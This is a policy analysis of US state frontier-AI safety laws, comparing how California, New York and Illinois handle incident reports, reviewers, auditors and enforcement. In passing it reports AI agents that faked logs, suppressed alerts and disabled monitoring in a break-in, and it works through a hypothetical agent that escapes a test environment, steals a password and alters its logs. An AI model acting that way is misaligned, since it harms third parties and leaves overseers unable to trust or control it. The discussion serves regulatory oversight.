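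Among the enacted laws, only New York's has broad rulemaking powers or a dedicated office. New York and Illinois charge developers for administering the law, but California does not. A dash in the table marks a point that published summaries of the bill do not make clear.

| Bill or law | Receives incident reports | Reviews them | Makes rules | Enforces | Funding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
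| California SB 1047, July 2024 version | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Attorney general; Labor Commissioner in some whistleblower cases | Developer fees and state budget | Replaced in August 2024 |
| California SB 1047, final version | Attorney general | No one has a duty to | Government Operations Agency, with board approval | Attorney general | State budget | Vetoed in September 2024 |
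| California SB 53 | Cal OES | Cal OES | Cal OES, only to accept federal standards | Attorney general | No developer fees | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Attorney general and emergency agency | — | — | Attorney general | — | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | DIGIT | DIGIT | DIGIT | Attorney general; DIGIT for registration and fees | Developer fees | Takes effect in January 2027 |
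| Illinois SB 315 | IEMA-OHS and attorney general | Both | No general power; IEMA-OHS accepts federal standards on its website | Attorney general; IEMA-OHS for registration and fees | Developer fees | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3312 | IEMA-OHS | — | — | — | — | Returned to Senate Assignments Committee in May 2026 |
| Illinois HB 4799 | Attorney general | — | — | — | — | Sent to House Rules Committee in February 2026 |
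| Illinois HB 4705 | Attorney general | — | — | — | — | Returned to House Rules Committee in March 2026 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, only to accept federal standards | Attorney general | No developer fees | Left committee in October 2025; related provisions still in negotiation |
| Michigan HB 4668 | No required state recipient | No one; attorney general may inspect redacted documents in full | No one | Attorney general | No developer fees | Sent to a second committee in September 2025 |
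| Minnesota HF 4532 | Attorney general | — | — | People harmed could sue; civil penalties also available | — | Introduced in 2026; not enacted |

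## Which bodies have the expertise to judge the reports?

No receiving body has yet shown publicly that its staff can judge a frontier developer's account of its own models. Emergency agencies, attorneys general and financial regulators each have skills for part of the work. The scarcest skill is judging whether a test of an AI model supports the developer's conclusion, and a new office would have as much trouble hiring for it as an existing one. Private experts could supply this skill under two laws that California passed in 2026, but the agency that will supervise them needs its own AI expertise.

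### What a reviewer has to judge

A large developer can face penalties for breaking its own safety framework, but nobody could prove a breach if the framework promised only "appropriate safeguards" before the release of any model with "significant" biological capabilities. Enforcement would be much easier if the framework named a test and the score that triggers extra safeguards. A lawyer can spot undefined words, but it may take a biologist to notice that a test measures textbook knowledge when the danger lies in laboratory skill.

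In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, John Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. If he is right, a state does not need staff who write technical rules, but it still needs people who can tell whether a developer has kept its commitments.

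Evaluations are harder to judge than frameworks. A developer might report that its model failed every attempt at a simulated cyberattack and conclude that the risk is low. A reviewer would want to know whether the testers gave the model the tools and time a determined attacker would have. The model might also have refused the task, or behaved differently because it recognized that it was being tested. Reviewers have no settled method for resolving these doubts. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field lacked a rigorous science of AI evaluation.

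Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length, describes what a competent review would involve. An independent evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and question the company. The evaluator would then publish its view of the report's rigor, whether the redactions were justified, and any key claims it disputed. SB 53 does not give Cal OES access to the unredacted reports, the models or the company.

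The reviewer of an incident report must decide whether the event was a one-off mistake or is likely to happen again. That judgment depends on evidence. After the summer's break-ins, outside researchers needed access to OpenAI's records to discover that its agents had faked logs. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. Even an excellent reviewer could therefore find that the logs needed to decide no longer exist.

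### What each kind of body already has

| Body | Skills it has | Skills it would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency agency | Coordinating a response; analyzing cyber threats; working with police and federal agencies | Judging model evaluations; reviewing a company's internal controls |
| Attorney general | Finding misleading statements; gathering evidence; going to court | Judging model evaluations; spotting danger before anyone breaks the law |
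| Financial regulator | Examining companies' controls; processing incident notices; handling confidential filings | Judging model evaluations; understanding weapons and loss-of-control risks |
| Dedicated office | Whatever its first employees bring | Its own procedures and nearly all of its staff |

An attorney general's office is probably best placed to judge whether a framework is specific enough to enforce, since its lawyers would have to prove a violation. A financial regulator has more practice checking whether a company follows its own procedures. Emergency agencies have the most relevant expertise when an incident resembles a conventional cyberattack or threatens public safety. All of them would need help with evaluations, which may be the best source of early warning.

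### Would a new office do better?

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that Congress should create a new expert agency. They compare current technology policy to software that programmers have patched too many times. Governments keep relying on laws written for other industries and purposes, and each new patch makes the next problem harder to fix. A state legislator could make a similar argument against adding AI reports to the duties of an office that coordinates wildfire response.

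A dedicated office can advertise for people who have tested AI models, which is difficult for an agency whose job descriptions and career paths suit other work. Its staff would also learn by reading the same companies' filings every quarter. They might notice that a developer had stopped running a test, or that two companies had reported the same odd behavior. Developers would also know whom to call, whereas in California a company with a question about a definition might reasonably contact Cal OES, the Department of Technology or the attorney general.

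Most of these benefits come from having a specialist team, which need not be a separate agency. New York put DIGIT inside DFS, and the state's attorney general created an AI unit without new legislation. A specialist team also needs enough work to learn from. Few models exceed the computing threshold and few events count as critical safety incidents, so an office might go a year without receiving a mandatory incident report. Quarterly summaries would then be its main source of experience.

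Supporters of using an existing agency can point to its secure systems, lawyers and working relationships. It may also start sooner. Cal OES had a reporting portal running in SB 53's first year, while DIGIT was slow to hire. But seven months in, Cal OES was still writing procedures for serious reports. An agency's legal powers also may not carry over to its new job. DFS's power to examine banks, for example, does not extend to AI developers.

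A better argument for a financial regulator is that its examiners can check whether a company has sound controls and follows them without knowing everything about its latest product. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI as organizations, because rules tied to a model's characteristics, such as computing power, may soon be out of date. It notes that American regulators commonly take this approach in financial services and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. Checking controls covers part of what these laws require, but it would not help anyone decide whether an evaluation had missed a dangerous capability.

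### How DFS has handled cybersecurity and cryptocurrency

DFS's cybersecurity regulation is the closest precedent for incident reporting under the RAISE Act. Since 2017, banks, insurers and other companies that DFS licenses have had to maintain a cybersecurity program, certify their compliance each year and notify DFS of serious incidents within 72 hours. Amendments in 2023 also required them to answer DFS's questions about an incident and update it as they learn more. The RAISE Act sets the same deadline but makes follow-up reports optional. DFS also examines the companies it licenses, so it can check their reports against its own findings.

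The system has missed serious problems. In July 2020, DFS brought its first charges under the regulation, against First American Title Insurance, whose website had exposed customers' mortgage records for years. The company's testers had found the flaw in December 2018, but it remained unfixed until the security journalist Brian Krebs reported on it in May 2019. Neither the annual certification nor the duty to report incidents had prompted the company to fix it. First American settled for $1 million in 2023. An AI developer could likewise send DIGIT a reassuring summary while one of its teams knew of a problem.

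Cryptocurrency is a better test of whether DFS can learn an unfamiliar technology. In 2015 the department introduced the BitLicense, a license for virtual-currency businesses. Critics complained that applying was slow and expensive, and several companies, including the exchange Kraken, stopped serving New Yorkers. DFS had granted only four licenses by the end of 2017. Benjamin Lawsky, the superintendent who wrote the rules, left to start a consultancy within weeks of finishing them. He later joined the board of Ripple, whose subsidiary held one of the four licenses.

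The department's later record is stronger. Its examiners found that Coinbase, one of the first companies it licensed, had inadequate controls against money laundering and a backlog of more than 100,000 alerts about suspicious transactions. In 2022 DFS required Coinbase to accept an independent monitor, and in January 2023 the company agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance. DFS evidently can build expertise in a new field, but doing so took years and relied on licensing and examination powers that DIGIT lacks.

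DFS's knowledge of AI so far seems to concern its effects on the companies DFS already regulates. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reported that DFS had told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new models could require them to update their cybersecurity risk assessments. Giving this advice doesn't require the ability to assess the models.

### What happens when an agency gets another mission

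In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan compared US federal agencies and found that regulators with other major duties tended to perform worse than agencies with a narrower focus. His main case was the Minerals Management Service, which collected revenue from offshore oil drilling and also regulated its safety before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Carrigan nevertheless cautioned against automatically splitting up such agencies, because separate bodies may fail to coordinate related work.

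His findings apply only loosely here. Cal OES earns no revenue from AI companies and has no duty to promote them, so its missions do not conflict the way collecting drilling revenue and overseeing safety did. The greater risk is that Cal OES will neglect the reports. During a bad fire season, nobody will blame its head for leaving a quarterly summary unread, particularly since the law does not require anyone to review it. This risk is lower at DIGIT because its staff work on technology, though it may have other duties too.

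Carrigan's warning about coordination also applies to California, where the Department of Technology advises on definitions but does not receive the incident reports. Moving the reports to a new agency would not help unless legislators also required that agency to share them with the department.

### What technical staff cost

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, gives some idea of what it takes to evaluate models in-house. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, it tests models to inform policymakers and works with some developers voluntarily on deeper analysis and safety checks. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. California's highest estimate for running the Frontier Model Division and its board for a year was also $10 million.

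By 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, eight or nine times the top of California's estimate. Pay is a problem for governments at any budget. The top salary on the ordinary US federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, while leading AI companies offered experienced researchers several times that, much of it in stock. In 2024, California's Department of Technology warned legislators of a similar problem with state salaries.

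A state that only reviews documents needs fewer people than an institute that runs its own tests. Three or four experienced evaluators could probably read every filing that today's laws produce and recognize when to call in a biologist or a cybersecurity specialist. The cost would rise sharply if states began deciding whether companies may release their models, because officials would then need to run or commission tests themselves, under pressure from a company waiting to launch. Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory federal vetting of this kind in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way.

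### California's plan to use outside experts

Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for expert AI auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 sets up a public registry for AI auditors in general. The Government Operations Agency will run both.

The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish application requirements and selection criteria by January 1, 2028. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff and can manage conflicts of interest. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

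Developers do not have to hire an IVO. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. A developer that gets an audit may mention it in court if sued over harm from its model, though the audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

SB 813 will do little to help Cal OES judge the reports it receives. Each IVO must report annually to the Government Operations Agency and the legislature, but only on its methods, its funding and governance, and changes to its application. The law does not require an IVO to send the state its findings about any model. An earlier draft would have required the annual report to address whether existing safeguards were adequate for observed and potential risks, according to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have given officials at least a general assessment from people who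 had examined the models.

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone from offering or conducting a covered AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must supply information about themselves, pay a fee and follow rules on independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate an auditor, remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some requirements, and the state Board of Accountancy would investigate complaints about them.

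Both laws respond to a shortage that the industry had cited against mandatory audits. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups told legislators that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", with no common standards and too few resources for complex audits. The Board of Accountancy warned more narrowly that an early version of AB 1405 would probably lead to inconsistencies in who performed audits and how, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). A registry should make it easier to find auditors and punish bad ones, but registration alone is weak evidence of competence.

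The Government Operations Agency estimated that the 2025 version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, the same range it had given for the Frontier Model Division and its board. It is odd that a registry of outside experts would cost as much as a regulator with its own technical staff, so both estimates may be rough.

Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028 but has no body to approve the auditors. California will designate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. An Illinois developer could presumably choose a California-designated IVO, if the agency has designated any by then. The designation would matter much more if legislators adopted the November proposal to make independent testing mandatory.

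### Who oversees the verifiers?

Legislators changed their answer to this question three times while SB 813 was moving through the legislature.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would oversee the private verifiers | What else was different |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Attorney general | Certification gave developers a legal presumption of reasonable care in injury lawsuits |
| January 2026 | A new commission under the Government Operations Agency | No such presumption; the commission could charge fees |
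| June 2026 | A seven-member commission in the Business and Consumer Services Agency | The commission would write minimum and advanced standards for AI audits |
| Final law | Government Operations Agency | No commission; the agency consults working groups |

The 2025 version of SB 813 resembled a plan by Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, the bill's sponsor. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposed that government-authorized private bodies certify developers that opted in, and that those developers be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Under the bill, the attorney general would have approved organizations whose certificates could help developers defend themselves in court. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the Department of Justice expected potentially significant costs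 from this work.

The June version came closest to creating a dedicated office. Its commission would have included two people from AI businesses, an academic who studied AI safety, representatives of workers and civil society, an accountant, and the attorney general or a deputy. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and critical infrastructure. Committee staff took the objection seriously and suggested more staff or specialist working groups. Legislators kept the working groups but dropped the commission.

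The Chamber's objection applies at least as well to the final law. The Government Operations Agency, which mostly oversees administrative departments, must now decide whether an applicant's methods for assessing dangerous AI are sound. It can learn from the working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers will know a lot about testing models, but they will also help write the criteria for the organizations that may later audit their employers.

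This can lead to regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. Payment can too. SB 813 lets an IVO accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. But verifiers know that a company that dislikes their conclusions can hire a different verifier next year.

Legislators also weakened the rules on auditors changing jobs. The 2025 version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of completing its audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in its audit. It replaces the ban on auditing a recent employer with a general rule against relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence.

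Strict limits on changing jobs would make hiring harder, because so few people can do this work. Since contributing to the Carnegie study *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic and Ball, who was on its advisory group, has moved to OpenAI, according to the affiliations that Ziosi and colleagues list. A third contributor went to Cal OES. The same small group may well end up advising the state, working for developers and auditing them, though these moves don't suggest that the study was biased. A dedicated office would have the same problem, because it would hire from that group too and deal with only a handful of companies.

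Other proposals would give the government more control over private verifiers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have federal officials assign verifiers to developers in its final phase, which would remove much of the verifiers' incentive to please the developers. Anthropic suggested public or pooled funding for evaluators. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have a federal center license verifiers, receive their audit results and refer problems for enforcement. In New York, supporters of a second RAISE Act want independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

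Each of these plans still requires public employees who can recognize a poor audit. ARI would build government capacity first. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that private firms take over testing only gradually, if a healthy market develops, and that the government keep the power to act when they fail. California, by contrast, has started recruiting verifiers before hiring many people who could check their work.

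## Who can act on a report, and how well does each arrangement enforce?

An official who spots a serious problem in a developer's report may have no power to act on it. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue over the violations that matter most, and the agencies that receive the reports have little or no power to impose penalties. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that any company had paid a penalty under SB 53, the only one of the three laws in force. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, but the claims he announced are based on older, more general laws.

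### Two ways to enforce

An attorney general's office usually hears about a possible violation from a victim, an employee or the press, then decides whether the case is worth its lawyers' time. It can demand documents by subpoena, and it either settles with the company or goes to court, where a judge decides whether the company broke the law. A court order can force a company to change how it operates, but getting one may take years.

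A supervising agency deals with the same companies all the time. A bank regulator, for example, knows which firms it oversees because they must register. It can ask for records without suspecting a violation, write rules to close gaps, and impose a fine after its own hearing. The company can usually appeal to a court, but the agency does not have to start there, so pursuing small violations is practical.

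None of the three laws creates a full supervising agency. New York's comes closest.

| Power | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register developers | No one | DIGIT | IEMA-OHS |
| Demand more information about an incident | Attorney general, by subpoena | Attorney general, by subpoena; perhaps DIGIT, through a rule | Attorney general, by subpoena |
| Inspect a developer's systems without a court case | No one | No one | No one, though private auditors review documents from 2028 |
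| Write binding rules | Cal OES, only to accept federal reporting standards | DIGIT | No general power |
| Fine a developer without going to court | No one | DIGIT, for registration failures | IEMA-OHS, for registration failures |
| Sue for the large penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

An attorney general's power to issue subpoenas comes from general state laws on fraud and deceptive business practices, so it would exist without the AI laws. California also has a general law that lets the heads of state departments issue subpoenas on matters within their jurisdiction. Cal OES might be able to rely on that law, but SB 53 doesn't mention this power.

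Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that DIGIT can also require extra information in the disclosure statement that large developers file, but that it must give notice and take public comments before it adopts a regulation. A new reporting rule would therefore help with the next incident, but probably not with one already under way.

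### An escaped agent under the three laws

To see how these powers work together, suppose that in March 2027 a large frontier developer that does business in all three states is testing how well a new model writes software. The model took more than 10^26 operations to train. On day 1, an agent running on the model gets out of the test environment, logs in to a delivery company's servers with a stolen password and copies customer records. The developer's staff notice on day 3 and shut the agent down. Nobody is hurt, and the delivery company spends $400,000 on repairs.

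The New York and Illinois laws apply only from January 2027, so if the agent had escaped in 2026, only California's law would have covered it.

The developer does not have to report the escape to anyone under any of the three laws, which define a critical safety incident in the same way. Nobody stole the model's weights. The developer did lose control of the model, but that counts only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody has been. The damage is $400,000, far below the $1 billion that would make it catastrophic. Deception by the model can also count, but so far the agent has hidden nothing. (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, gives New York's threshold for catastrophic risk as 100 people, but the amended New York law uses 50, like the other two.)

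Suppose that on day 10 engineers find that the agent altered its activity logs to conceal the login. This looks like a deceptive technique that subverts the developer's monitoring. The test measured programming skill, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception should not apply. The remaining condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer and the regulator could argue about that for a long time. The developer would say that a stolen password and a modest repair bill do not show such an increase. The regulator might answer that a model that can leave a closed network and hide what it did could do the same at a power company.

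None of the laws defines "materially increased". The developer alone first decides whether to report an event, and it does not have to tell the state about events it considered but decided not to report.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable if the agent hid nothing | No | No | No |
| Reportable if it altered its logs | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | DIGIT | IEMA-OHS and attorney general |
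| Deadline | Day 25 | Day 13 | Day 13 |
| Who can demand more | Attorney general | Attorney general; DIGIT if it already has a suitable rule | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty for hiding a reportable incident, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the safety framework, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | None until 2028 |

The deadlines assume that the developer learned enough on day 10 to recognize a reportable incident. In California, the developer could try to argue that it "discovered" the incident only when its lawyers concluded that the event qualified. New York and Illinois leave less room for this argument because their deadlines run from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

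The separate 24-hour rule covers only a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the agent had entered a hospital's network and endangered patients, but had not yet harmed any of them and had deceived nobody, then on a literal reading the event would not be a critical safety incident. None of these laws would then require the developer to warn anyone, although it would have other strong reasons to do so.

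A developer that reports the escape on time has not violated the reporting rules, and the escape itself is not a violation. To win a penalty, an attorney general would have to show another violation, such as breaking a promise in the safety framework to keep test systems off the internet. Illinois could not use that argument in March 2027, because its General Assembly delayed the duty to have and follow a framework until 2028.

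If a court found that the developer had hidden a reportable incident, the three penalties could total up to $3 million. That is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in this category and a far smaller share for the largest. DIGIT and IEMA-OHS could not add to this amount, because their penalties concern registration and fees.

The victim might still tell the state about the escape. California requires a hacked company to send the attorney general a copy of its notice to customers if the breach affects more than 500 residents. The delivery company could also use the public reporting channel in any of the three states, although officials would not have to read its report.

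### Do companies report less to a body that can sue them?

Illinois sends incident reports directly to the attorney general, while California and New York send them to an agency that may pass them on. A legislator might prefer the second arrangement because a company would probably speak more freely to an office that can't sue it. The best-known evidence for this comes from aviation.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the following year and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licenses.

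NASA has no power over pilots. Its analysts may call the person who filed a report with questions, and they remove identifying details before sharing their findings. The FAA's own rules bar it from using the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who files within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. NASA has received about two million reports since 1976.

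We can't tell from that number how many reports pilots would have sent to the FAA. Denmark is a better test because it changed the rules for one group. A 2001 law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported a mistake within 72 hours. In the first year, reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50, and controllers filed about 980 reports in all, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). The increase probably came from more reporting rather than more mistakes. Denmark kept a penalty for failing to report, so a controller who stayed silent took a bigger risk than one who admitted an error.

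Pilots and controllers are individuals worried about their careers, whereas an AI developer is a company with lawyers who will edit the report, so research on pollution is a closer comparison in this respect. *Coerced Confessions* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2008) studied a federal program that reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own environmental violations. Companies were more likely to disclose violations if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, but also if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them, which made the threat of being caught credible.

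The frontier AI laws have one body receive reports and another enforce the law, but they lack the protections that seem to have mattered in aviation. None of the three laws stops an attorney general from using an incident report as evidence. In New York, DIGIT must consider sending each report to the attorney general. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, DIGIT may weigh factors including the severity of the incident, any continuing danger and the need to coordinate with other agencies. A developer's lawyers would have to assume that the attorney general might eventually read anything they send to Cal OES or DIGIT.

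For that reason, the Illinois arrangement probably makes developers only slightly less candid. Any effect should show up mainly in borderline cases, such as the altered logs in the invented example, and in how much a developer writes in its "short and plain statement". A legislature that wanted fuller reports could bar the attorney general from using the report itself as evidence but still let the office investigate independently and punish concealment.

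Separation loses information. Cal OES might keep a report to itself, and California also splits the evidence about a company between two agencies. Employees' warnings usually go to the attorney general, while the developer's own reports go to Cal OES. If an employee contradicted the company's report, perhaps nobody would compare the two. SB 53's new whistleblower protections, as AGORA reproduces them, cover disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but do not name Cal OES. An older, broader California law may protect an employee who goes there. Illinois avoided the problem by naming both IEMA-OHS and the attorney general.

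### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under the law. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The accusation did not depend on a confidential filing.

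OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how much harm they could help cause. Chief executive Sam Altman said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing the model.

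OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods). It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report that came with the model.

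Critics disputed both parts of this defense. Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 1047 and is now general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

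The dispute would make a difficult court case. Because the developer wrote the framework, a judge would have to decide how much its own unclear drafting should count in its favor. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, but it does not excuse breaking the framework. A sincere misreading might therefore reduce the penalty, but it would still be a violation. The judge would then have to assess the proxy tests, with experts testifying for both sides.

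The case could fail at the outset because GPT-5.3-Codex may be below the computing threshold, as may the models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not raise this defense in its reply to Nolan, but said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, it had announced no action over the model. That could mean it found no violation, is still investigating, or never investigated. The Midas Project's accusation has not yet led to a public ruling on what counts as violating a framework.

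### What Bonta has done since

The attack on Hugging Face drew a much stronger response. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). At the end of that month he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, and his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Around the same time, he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

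He sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports two main claims. The first is that OpenAI's practices endanger the public and are therefore a public nuisance, a legal category that long predates AI. The second is that its safety promises were deceptive.

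Bonta had good reasons to choose these claims. Cal OES had already concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Under SB 53 he could also seek only a civil penalty, but he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The legislature allowed such claims by stating that SB 53 does not limit remedies under existing law.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions.

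The case against OpenAI uses some of what the company itself had made public. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cited an OpenAI research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers' lawyers may now advise their clients to publish less. The suit may also encourage companies to fix problems before they have anything to disclose. It is too early to tell which effect is larger.

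Bonta sued about four months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is impressively fast. But his case was unusually visible, since the victim and OpenAI had both announced the attack. He also says in his complaint that the full extent of OpenAI's violations remains unknown because of the company's lack of transparency. If an attorney general with subpoena power still doesn't know the full extent, Cal OES is unlikely to know much more.

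### Who checks that developers comply?

The advocacy group ARI had predicted this kind of enforcement in a critique of SB 53 as a model for federal law. It wrote that the statute "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

The record so far supports this criticism. An advocacy group raised the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation after reading public documents, and the Hugging Face case began with announcements by the companies involved. The internal-use summaries that developers write give Cal OES regular information, but SB 53 gives it no means of checking their accuracy.

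ARI also has a second objection, which better verification would not solve. SB 53 does not require a framework to be effective. A developer could state in its framework that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk, and it can drop a commitment by publishing a new version with a justification. Even a well-staffed regulator could therefore enforce only the commitments that developers chose to make. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, made much the same point to Nolan, remarking on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

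SB 53 strengthens whistleblowing more than any other part of this system. Its protections cover warnings about any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, including those below the computing threshold. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without waiting for the attorney general and may recover legal fees, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Connecticut has adopted similar protections, and its ban on retaliation took effect in October 2026. But tips are not systematic either, because they depend on someone noticing a problem and being willing to risk their career to report it.

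Illinois's audits will be the first regular check by someone outside the company, but they do not begin until 2028.

### California's privacy law has two enforcers

California's attorney general and a dedicated agency already share enforcement of the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets residents find out what data companies hold about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. The attorney general began enforcing the act in July 2020. That November, voters approved a ballot measure that created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which gained enforcement powers in July 2023.

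The agency can write rules, audit companies and impose fines after an administrative hearing, while the attorney general has to go to court. Both can seek the same penalties, originally $2,500 per violation or $7,500 for an intentional one, but they can't both punish a company for the same violation. The agency must pause its case if the attorney general wants to pursue it, and the attorney general can't sue for penalties over a violation once the agency has decided the case.

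| | Attorney general | Privacy agency |
|---|---|---|
| Staff for this law | 23 new positions, by the office's 2019 estimate | A few dozen employees |
| Yearly budget for this law | About $4.7 million at first, by the same estimate | At least $10 million, guaranteed by the ballot measure |
| First announced penalty | August 2022 | March 2025 |
| Cases with penalties by the end of 2025 | 6 | 3, plus small fines on data brokers under a related law |
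| Total penalties in those cases | About $5.6 million | About $2.3 million, excluding the data brokers |
| Largest penalty | $1.55 million (Healthline) | $1.35 million (Tractor Supply) |

The attorney general and the agency each averaged roughly $1 million a year in penalties from the time they could act, and both took about two years to announce a first penalty. The attorney general appears to have done more with less money, but the office had a three-year head start, and the agency's budget also paid for work that produces no fines, including detailed regulations on risk assessments and cybersecurity audits.

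An attorney general also does not have to wait for complaints. In 2021, Bonta's office checked the websites of many online retailers, which led to its first settlement, with the cosmetics chain Sephora. Administrative powers do not guarantee cooperation. When Tractor Supply resisted a subpoena from the agency, the agency had to ask a court to enforce it.

These results may not carry over to AI. Privacy law covers thousands of companies, and an investigator can test from outside a company whether its website honors a request to stop selling data. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and the evidence about those models is mostly on the companies' own computers. The totals also leave out companies that changed their behavior after a warning. In 2021 the attorney general's office reported that 75 percent of the businesses it had notified fixed the problem within the 30 days then allowed.

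DIGIT also lacks the broad powers that make the privacy agency an independent enforcer. Its role is closer to the agency's work on data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information. Brokers that fail to register with the state owe $200 a day, and the agency has fined several of them, mostly tens of thousands of dollars each. These cases are easy to prove because the agency can simply check whether a company is registered. New York's first penalties under the RAISE Act could well be of the same kind, at $1,000 a day.

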